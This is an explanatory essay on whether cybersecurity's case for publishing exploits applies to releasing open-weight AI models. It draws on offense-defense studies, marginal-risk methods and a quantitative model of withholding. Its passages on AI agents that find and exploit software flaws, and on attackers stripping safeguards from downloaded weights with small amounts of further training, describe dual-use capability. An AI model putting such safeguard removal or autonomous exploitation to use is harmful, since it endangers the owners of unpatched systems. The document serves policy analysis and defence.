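# Released exploits and released AI models: whether cybersecurity's case for openness carries over

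## Exploits, AI models and the argument from precedent

By long tradition, computer security researchers who discover how to break into a program often release the code that does it, and free toolkits collect such code for anyone to use. Many people in the field have concluded that this practice helps defenders more than attackers. Advocates of open AI models, which anyone can download and run, cite that record as a reason to expect the same of AI. Critics answer that a capable model differs from attack code in ways that make the record a poor guide. Much of the disagreement is about what a software fix does to a published attack, and whether anything does the same to a published model.

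### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose ten thousand offices use a program called Inkwell to receive documents over a network and queue them for printing. Inkwell sets aside 256 bytes of memory for each document's name but never checks that the name fits. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully composed one makes the computer run the sender's instructions. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do.

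A researcher finds the flaw with a *fuzzer*, a program that finds flaws by feeding software many malformed inputs and noting which ones cause a crash. A crash shows only that something is wrong, so the researcher works for some days more and writes a fifty-line script that takes over the machine by sending a document with exactly the right name. The script is an *exploit*, code or a procedure that takes advantage of one particular vulnerability, and it works only on Inkwell.

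Until Inkwell's maker fixes the flaw, it is a *zero-day*, whether or not the maker knows about it. The researcher reports it privately, and two months later the maker releases a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is a single line that rejects long names. Once the maker announces the patch, the zero-day becomes a *known flaw* (specialists say "n-day"). It is still dangerous, because a patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Each office that updates is one fewer target for the script, but if six thousand update in the first month, the other four thousand remain vulnerable. Around this time the researcher publishes the exploit, and someone adds it to an *attack framework*, a reusable toolkit, such as Metasploit, that can hold many exploits. Criminals use these frameworks, as do penetration testers, whom companies hire to break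 into their own systems.

The behaviour of an AI model, by contrast, depends on its weights, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes as the numerical values that a model has learned in training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An *agent* combines a model with tools, such as a command line, and a loop in which the model reads the result of each step before choosing the next. It can take many steps towards a goal by itself.

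Suppose somebody points an agent at Inkwell after every office has installed the patch. The fifty-line script no longer works. The agent might find nothing, or it might read through the program, notice that Inkwell also fails to check the paper size it receives, and write a new exploit for that flaw.

### The precedent in its advocates' words

Cable and Black give an official version of the argument in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. Both worked on open-source software security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence. They acknowledged that people had debated tools that serve both defenders and attackers for several decades, but reported a "general consensus among the security community" that publishing them does more good than harm, partly because adversaries would often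 obtain them anyway, "whether or not they are open sourced". The precedent therefore rests on two premises, that defenders gain a lot from publication and that secrecy would not have denied attackers much. From these, Cable and Black inferred that society also stands to benefit from open AI tools of this kind, though they cautioned that nobody can foresee every use of AI.

Cable and Black wrote their post in about April 2024. They mention that CISA had answered an NTIA consultation on open weights the month before, and GitHub's answer to the same consultation is dated 27 March (GitHub, 2024). The models now in dispute did not yet exist. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) date the arrival of reasoning models to the beginning of 2025 and a marked jump in hacking ability to around November of that year. After that jump, an existing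 penetration-testing agent, cochise, reportedly improved by a factor of 16 to 25. This doesn't make what Cable and Black said about the history of security tools any less true, but their argument from those tools to AI was based on much weaker models.

People working with newer models still argue from precedent, but they can accept the precedent and disagree about when to release a model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that most security tooling has historically benefited defenders more than attackers. Its example is fuzzers, which people feared would help attackers find flaws faster when they first came into large-scale use. They did, but fuzzers such as AFL are now a critical part of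 defence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect language models to go the same way "eventually", but thought that attackers might come out ahead in the short term. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners and open-source developers. *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published two weeks later by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, argues for openness now, on the grounds that open models and tools give defenders the same class of capability that attackers can get, which would otherwise be limited to a few wealthy organisations.

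A related argument compares open models with open-source software such as Linux, whose code outsiders can inspect and repair. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, find the comparison weaker than it looks, because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data. Outsiders who discover a fault can then adjust the model, but they can rarely trace the fault to its origin or rebuild the model without it. Newer CISA guidance, described in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), similarly advises organisations to evaluate "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, and to treat a model with undisclosed training data as proprietary software of incomplete provenance. Black, who has left CISA, told CyberScoop that she applauded the guidance. It does not retract the 2024 statement about attack tools,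 because it deals with whether an organisation can trust a model that it installs, and a model its owner can fully trust may still be very good at breaking into other people's computers.

### Four claims inside one objection

Critics often argue against the precedent by saying that an exploit is one attack, while a model is a source of attacks. This argument contains four factual claims.

1. A model stays useful after any one patch. The Inkwell script dies with its flaw, while a model can turn to other software.
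2. A model finds new flaws, including some that nobody has reported.
3. A model adapts to its target. It can examine how a particular network is set up and change its approach, where a fixed exploit fails if the version or the settings are not the expected ones.
4. A model acts fast and with little human direction, so one person can run many attacks at once, and a person without much skill can run a competent one.

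None of the four implies the rest. A model that is poor at finding new flaws could stay useful for years by writing exploits from public notices of known flaws, since new notices keep coming. A fuzzer finds new flaws, but it only produces a list of crashes and doesn't attack anyone. A program could survey a network, pick the most suitable of a hundred old exploits and wait for a person to approve each step, so it would adapt without discovering anything or acting quickly. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread from machine to machine without human direction, but it carried one fixed exploit.

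Even a model that is good at finding flaws may be poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Testing only for discovery would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

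These claims call for different defences. If models mainly exploit known flaws, quicker patching helps a great deal, but it does nothing against a flaw that has no patch. A report of a very fast attack that used old exploits is evidence about speed, not evidence that models find new flaws.

Happe and colleagues instead distinguish three properties, which they call "not derivable from one another". An agent's behaviour is hard to predict or explain, its impact is open-ended, and its users no longer need long training. They find a precedent for each. Fuzzers had an open-ended scope of discovery, but they needed serious infrastructure and harmed nothing by themselves. Metasploit opened exploits to a much wider public, but its modules were curated and an operator chose the targets. They argue that a tool with only one of these properties is still limited in other ways that can compensate, and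 they know of no earlier class of attack tool that combined all three. This is an argument from classification, and they do not measure how much each property adds, but it does identify a real gap in the historical record. Decades of experience with fuzzers and frameworks show how defenders coped with these properties one or two at a time. That experience provides almost no evidence about the combination, and it supports a forecast of disaster no more than a forecast of benefit.

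### What nobody can call back

Nobody can recall an exploit or a model's weights once others have copied them. NTIA explains that a developer who publishes weights cannot withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but users who have downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to avoid control by any one party. Still, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal from the large platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

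Exploits and models differ in what defenders can do after release. In the Inkwell case, one patch from the maker makes every copy of the exploit script useless against any machine that installs it, so no one has to track down the copies. No single patch does this to a model. Inkwell's maker can fix the paper-size flaw that the agent found, but attackers can still use the agent on the next flaw and on every other program in the office.

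A developer could patch a model by publishing a new version that refuses to help with attacks, but this works better for closed models than for open-weight ones. A company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update. An office installs Inkwell's patch to protect itself, but someone who wants to misuse the old model has no such reason to switch to a safer one.

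A similar gap exists before release. The author of an exploit can warn the maker of the affected software and hold the code back until a patch is out, or even until users have installed it. Happe and colleagues consider this practically infeasible for a general agent, which has no particular target and so no particular maker to warn. A model's developer can do part of this by running the model before release and reporting the flaws it finds. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, but more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. A developer also can't report flaws that the model misses in its first months and finds only later, when someone else is using it.

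The contrast is not absolute, however. Organisations that are slow to install patches stay exposed, sometimes for years. Model weights do nothing without hardware and the software that turns a model into an agent. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates that running a model of that size would take about a hundred high-end processors and cost about $10,000 a day, which it describes as a rough guess. That would exclude casual attackers but not well-funded ones, and a smaller model with the same skill would cost less to run. Cable and Black also recommended a broader defence than patching, in which software is "secure by design", built so that whole classes of flaw do not arise.

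### What would undo the precedent

The argument from precedent is that releasing exploits has helped defenders more than attackers. A difference between models and exploits defeats this argument only if it means that attackers would gain more than defenders from a model's release. Fuzzers also differed from exploits, since they found new flaws and stayed useful after those flaws were patched, but they ended up helping defenders more.

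An open model's ability to find new flaws can help either side. Inkwell's maker can run the model over its own code before shipping and remove the paper-size flaw, so an attacker who later runs the same model gains nothing. But if the attacker looks first, or if the maker finds the flaw and the offices take months to update, the same ability helps the attacker. The outcome depends on how quickly a finding becomes an installed fix, and speed seems to favour the attacker. Hugging Face divides the work of defence into detection, verification, coordination and the spread of patches. A model can plainly speed up detection, but the spread of patches depends on thousands of separate owners, and an attacker has no equivalent wait.

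The precedent's other premise, that attackers would have got the tools anyway, can fail independently. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who lack a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding can delay defenders more than attackers. Commey does not conclude that release is therefore better, because opportunists with no other route gain almost the whole capability from a release, and copies that nobody can recall may cause irreversible losses. Either effect can be large enough to change which option is better.

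The answer may also change over time. Happe and colleagues expect agents to favour attackers in the short term but allow that they may spread good defensive practice in the long run, which is close to Anthropic's view. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling that found a growing consensus among experts that the balance may favour offence, at least for now. This is in some tension with the consensus of 2024, although the polling concerns AI's effect on security and the earlier consensus concerned the effect of publishing tools. If the balance favoured offence for two years, that would be a reason to hold a model back for two years, but the precedent would still hold afterwards.

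At least one developer rates its model in roughly these terms. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a "Limited" cyber rating requires that the model neither materially shift the balance between offence and defence nor materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The second condition tests marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do, and it becomes easier to meet each time another developer releases a capable model.

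## When publishing an attack capability helps defenders

Computer security's publication practices entered the debate about AI releases in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English text and had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the decision also drew their arguments from security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and one of them objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

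Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the AI debate had borrowed conclusions as well as vocabulary from computer security. Publishing software flaws often improves security, but only because of particular facts about software. They listed the factors that determine whether publication helps defenders in any field, then examined how far AI resembles software on those factors.

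### What the balance depends on

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing knowledge helps people who want to cause a particular harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it. The paper leaves out all benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication that helps attackers more may still be worthwhile.

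A publication matters less if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. Another researcher might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers disregard this possibility, because if each reasons that somebody else will publish soon, everybody publishes. A researcher should instead consider which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

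Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without costly equipment and a lot of extra know-how. Even defensive knowledge can help attackers, since the design of a detection system shows them what to avoid.

Together, these two considerations mean that publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. People with too little skill can't use the publication, and people about as skilled as its author would probably have made the discovery themselves. The width of the zone depends on what the author publishes. An exploit that anyone can run extends it downwards to "script kiddies", who use attack tools they could not have written. A discovery that only a handful of scientists could make extends it upwards, because even very capable attackers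 would not have made it alone. Trained model weights are especially useful to people who could not pay for the training.

Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or lack the skill to act on a warning. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people would start working on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. A website's owner can fix a fault for all visitors at once, but door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and by his own account there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal.

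### From one exploit to a model that finds flaws

The Inkwell exploit does well on this test. Other people could plausibly find the missing length check, since Shevlane and Dafoe consider software flaws normally easier to find than scientific discoveries. The finished script takes almost no skill to run, which counts against publishing it. But Inkwell's maker can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. A warning about one specific flaw is also valuable when a program may have many hidden ones. Shevlane and Dafoe see a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

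Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because AI can exploit social arrangements that are hard to patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising one another by voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but deploying it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some of them.

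This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that breaks into computers, because its targets are programs, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe digital systems as generally the easiest to patch at scale. Someone could even use their framework to defend releasing such a model, arguing that it finds software flaws and that these can be fixed easily and completely. Anyone who objects to its release therefore needs a separate argument.

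That argument starts from the premise that an AI developer releases a capability rather than a single flaw. A patch stops an exploit script from working, but the model remains useful for other attacks. This changes the answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions.

Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers would have obtained a capability without its publication, either by finding the particular flaw that a script exploits or by getting hold of an equally capable model. The likelihood of independent discovery is a major part of the case for publishing exploits, but it supports releasing models much less because hardly any attackers can train one. Attackers could steal a model or buy access to one, but for most of them the likeliest route is another developer's open release, which Shevlane and Dafoe want publishers to disregard.

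Whether attackers can apply the model is less clear. An agent supplies much of the skill that its user lacks, but the largest models need expensive hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguish four tiers of user:

- ordinary users, who run what they can download and don't modify weights
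- skilled developers with a single machine and public tools for adjusting models
- professional teams that can retrain a model fully and build agents around it
- actors with expertise and computing resources comparable to a developer's

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the tiers more important than any one tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and put the altered copy online, where ordinary users can download it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. This extends the Goldilocks zone downwards. Hardware costs have the opposite effect, and they expect misuse of the very largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

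The release is less useful to defenders as a warning, since everyone already knows that software contains flaws. They benefit only if somebody runs the model on the software they depend on, confirms what it finds and writes the patches. Most findings will have a fix, just as the Inkwell flaw did. Getting the fixes to everyone is a bigger problem, because a model that finds flaws in a hundred programs leaves an office with a hundred patches to install, from makers who respond at very different speeds. An attacker may need only one flaw that the office hasn't patched. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that smaller organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented defenders, although they make up much of the critical infrastructure and sometimes give attackers a way into bigger targets.

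Publishing an exploit helps defenders only if one patch reaches most users quickly. To benefit from publishing an AI model that can find vulnerabilities, defenders have to stay ahead of attackers for as long as there are vulnerabilities left to find.

### Risk compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing open models based on what attackers could do without them. It defines marginal risk as the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and only then looks for evidence of added risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions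 behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through one cybersecurity case, the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools first, and many relied on several layers of protection, so one unpatched flaw would not give an attacker access to everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the discovery of flaws with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company that monitors its users will have trouble telling whether a request to find a program's flaws comes from the program's maker or an attacker. They argued that defenders gain more than attackers from fast, automated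 analysis because defenders have better access to their own systems.

The finding dates from February 2024, and an absence of successful attacks with the open models of that time is weak evidence about later ones. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding flaws, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between offence and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. An open release weakens the first assumption because it gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Defenders then have better tools only if they received the model earlier or have access to a stronger closed one.

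The method has lasted better than the finding, and Tse and colleagues adopt it. They hold that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. They propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for releases that exceed the best closed models, and only light checks for those well below them. They would also compare models in their most dangerous form, after testers have tried to remove the safeguards by further training, since attackers can do this too.

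However, Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. Suppose five successive releases are each 10% better at finding flaws than the best open model before them. Each might pass as a minor addition because its developer uses the previous release as the baseline, but the fifth would be about 61% better than the model that people started with. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to disregard what others will publish would prevent this, but it could also lead a developer to withhold a model when an equally good one is already online, which would not protect anyone from the model already available.

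Marginal risk is the appropriate measure for predicting what a single release will do, and a developer who reasons that its own release changes nothing may be right. But when a government or an industry body sets a rule for many developers, the rule affects whether rival models appear at all, so Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the better one for that purpose.

### Who withholding delays

Commey's model of release replaces the general idea of a substitute with rates. A laboratory already has a model that could serve attack or defence, and somebody who cares about society as a whole chooses one of four policies:

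- controlled access, for instance through a hosted service
- a head start for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

Three groups respond. *Sophisticated adversaries* have the means to pursue substitutes when the laboratory restricts its model. *Opportunistic adversaries* become more numerous as access gets easier. *Defenders* are scattered software maintainers and organisations. Of the attackers in Lohn's more detailed list, states and the larger criminal organisations would mostly belong to the first group, and thrill seekers who depend on public hacking tools to the second.

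A substitute for a restricted model only has to be adequate for the task. Lohn similarly observes that a better model provides no benefit if the task is simple enough for an inferior one. An actor might develop or steal a substitute, buy access through an intermediary, train a model on the restricted one's outputs, or wait for a rival's release. Models also leak, as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly did before its official release (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

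Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members obtain an adequate substitute under restriction. Because the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding next month doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted, and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average.

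Commey's Proposition 1 is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey measures access as the expected time a group has the capability, counting earlier years more heavily than later ones. For a group that finds substitutes at rate λ (lambda), this equals λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ (rho) is the discount rate, so access always increases with λ. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years under restriction and defenders about 1.90. Immediate access would give either group 2.86.

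The proposition is nearly a truism, and Commey calls the paper's analytic results elementary. It is still useful because many arguments for withholding a model assume that doing so gives defenders time. If the most concerning adversaries find substitutes before defenders do, restriction means they have the capability for longer than defenders do.

Proposition 2 concerns how much release adds by a given date. After t years of restriction, a group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to 1. If q is the capability's usefulness to the group, release therefore adds q × e^(−λt), the usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. The table shows this amount after one year, with the same q for every group.

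| Group | Rate λ per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | about 0 | about 0% | nearly q |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because defenders are more likely to still lack the capability. The gap narrows if the capability is more useful to adversaries. Commey's baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds 0.43 to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. The result also depends on the rate at which each side would acquire the capability without release. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, so release adds 0.82q to adversaries and only 0.22q to defenders.

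### How the ranking reverses

Opportunists gain the most in the table, about twice as much as defenders. To compare the groups, Commey multiplies each gain by the harm that a unit of capability causes or prevents in that group's hands, and adds a separate term for irreversible loss. This term covers expected losses, beyond ordinary misuse, that arise because nobody can recall the weights.

Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it. The defenders' extra gain is then worth 0.11q, so release makes things worse if the harm from opportunists and any irreversible loss together exceed that amount. With no irreversible loss, release breaks even when opportunists as a group do about 11% as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries. If defenders instead prevent twice as much harm per unit, that break-even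 point rises to about 61%.

The assumption that opportunists have no substitute is doubtful, though. They can't steal or train a model, but they can download a rival developer's open one. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. If an open model caught up with the withheld one that quickly, all three groups could have a substitute before the year was over, and release would then add little to what any of them could do. Until then it would still add a great deal, so withholding the model would give all defenders a few more months. The value of withholding would depend on how they used that time.

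That is the idea behind giving selected defenders a head start, which resembles the private warning that Inkwell's maker received. Commey's Proposition 5 gives the probability that a representative defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, where protection takes an average of about five months to deploy, this probability is about 60% with a six-month head start and only about 72% with an unlimited one, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. With a two-week head start, roughly the delay before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, it is about 9%. Selected defenders who can deploy within days would do much better, but a short delay does little for ordinary ones.

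Safeguards are the other way to limit what opportunists gain. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove safeguards, but that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. The 62% could fall if copies without safeguards circulate, because a casual attacker only needs to find one. Tse and colleagues report that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

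### What the numbers can support

With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by release with safeguards. It scores −1.07 on the paper's welfare scale, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted release −1.96. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the model capped head starts at two years and the optimum is close to that cap.

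Nobody has measured the model's inputs. Commey, the sole author of the preprint, assumed values for illustration and discloses using AI tools to develop and revise the text and code. To test how much these assumptions matter, Commey varied thirteen of them together, in 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of these, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range allowed for each input. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, where it is almost level with release with safeguards.

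Some of openness's advantage in these results comes from general benefits unrelated to attackers, such as privacy, competition and local control. The baseline sets these much higher for open release than for controlled access. Controlled access wins 31.5% of the time in the quarter of cases where Commey sets these benefits lowest, and 6.5% of the time in the quarter where they are highest. The benefits may be real, but computer security's experience with published exploits is not evidence for them.

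The constant rates are another simplification. A rival's open release immediately gives a substitute to everyone who can run it, so a laboratory that expects such a release next month is in a very different position from one that expects none for two years, even if the average wait is the same.

Commey also keeps q constant over time. A constant q would be wrong for a single exploit, which becomes less useful as offices install the patch. A model could also become less useful to attackers if defenders used it to find and fix flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. How far its usefulness would fall depends on how many flaws are left to find.

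## Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

If defenders run a new model first, the number of flaws left to find could fall, because each flaw they fix is also gone for attackers. On this view, a model becomes less useful for attacks over time, though more slowly than an exploit does. The argument holds only if flaws are scarce enough to run low and attackers and defenders find mostly the same ones. Security researchers were disputing both points twenty years ago.

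### The case against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla asked whether the effort people put into finding flaws did any measurable good. When a researcher finds a flaw and the maker publishes it with a patch, attackers learn about it the same day and break into machines that don't yet have the patch. Rescorla called the cost of these break-ins C_pub. When an attacker finds the flaw first, attackers exploit it privately until somebody notices, which adds a further cost, C_priv. The maker then publishes a patch, and the public break-ins follow anyway.

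A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet therefore does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. If p is the chance of that, disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation did half as much damage as public exploitation, the chance of rediscovery would have to be above two-thirds for disclosure to pay off. Even if attackers were certain to find every flaw eventually, most people would rather suffer the harm later than now. Rescorla calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, an attacker's discovery would have to do about 12% more damage than a researcher's before disclosure paid off.

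To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws. If researchers were finding a large share of them, discoveries should become rarer as a program aged. He used records from ICAT, a public database, to follow four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a clear decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerated any decline, still gave the flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. It remained possible that the supply wasn't shrinking at all.

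An inexhaustible supply of flaws would weaken the case for releasing a model, because attackers could go on finding flaws indefinitely while defenders would mostly be fixing ones that no attacker would ever have found. But Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of known kinds of flaws, and allowed that research on finding flaws automatically might be well worth doing. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, and he thought the data were poor.

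### What happened to OpenBSD's old flaws

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered Rescorla with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority, so if even its flaws weren't running low, those of other systems presumably weren't either. ICAT often failed to list old versions that contained a flaw, which made the flaw look newer than it was, so Ozment and Schechter used OpenBSD's own record of changes to find when each flaw had entered the code.

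Ozment and Schechter then followed the flaws already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998, for seven and a half years. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Of the seven statistical models they tried for how discoveries tail off, only one fitted acceptably, and it estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. Since 87 had been found, that implies about 42 were still hidden. The old flaws were also slow to be found, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

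This is good evidence that reports of old flaws fell, but weaker evidence that the flaws themselves were running out. Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, could not measure how much effort went into finding flaws, and reports would also fall if people lost interest in old code. A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports Ozment and Schechter's reading. They extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with age. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

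### How much protection a 95% fix rate buys

Suppose Inkwell began with 2,000 flaws and its maker has found and fixed 1,900 of them, or 95%. An attacker now does enough searching to have found 20 flaws in the original program, at random and independently of the maker. Each of the 20 has a 5% chance of being unfixed, so on average one of them works. The chance that none works is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. An attacker who has done about a hundredth of the maker's work therefore still has a flaw that works in nearly two cases out of three.

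Small changes in a high fix rate matter a lot. If the maker fixes 99% of flaws, the chance that the attacker has no working flaws rises to 82%. If it fixes only 67.6%, the estimate for OpenBSD's old flaws, the attacker can expect six or seven working flaws, and the chance of having none is below one in a thousand.

The expected value in this example comes from a model in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). If a program has N flaws, and defenders find D of them while an attacker finds A, the attacker can expect to find A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defenders don't know about. The table applies this formula to Inkwell when both sides find the same number of flaws.

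| Flaws each side finds, out of 2,000 | Expected flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 500 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,500 | 375 |
| 1,900 | 95 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and found that it held under reasonable changes to their assumptions. Rescorla's pessimism is consistent with the early stage, when both sides have found few of the flaws.

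Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool for finding flaws as an increase in effort on both sides. Such a tool helps attackers at first, and helps defenders later if it becomes good enough to find most of the flaws. This gives some support to the view that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders eventually. It doesn't show how long the short term will last, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, or therefore how close the program is to the point where more effort starts to favour defenders.

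### When both sides run the same model

The example assumed that attacker and defender search independently, which is unlikely if they use the same model. If the model reliably finds ten of the attacker's 20 flaws, the maker will already have fixed those ten, while its chance of having found each of the others is unchanged. The attacker then has on average half a working flaw instead of one, and the chance of having none rises from 36% to 60%. If the overlap is complete, the attacker has no working flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might well overlap more than those found by people, and that this would favour defenders.

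People have disputed how much overlap there is since the argument began. In a mailing-list exchange about the 2004 paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that rediscovery was an open question that had received too little study.

Anthropic's scanning of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other models has produced newer evidence. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that somebody had already patched when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates by November. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws. The duplicates suggest considerable overlap, but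 the total alone doesn't show how many were other people's discoveries and how many were flaws the same scan had found twice.

Overlap protects defenders only against a model no better than their own. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Extra effort may explain some of the difference, but two versions of a browser share most of their code, so the older model had evidently missed many flaws. The flaws that remain after a thorough search are the ones the defenders' model can't find. An attacker with a better model might find all of Inkwell's last 100 flaws, and having fixed 95% would then offer little reassurance.

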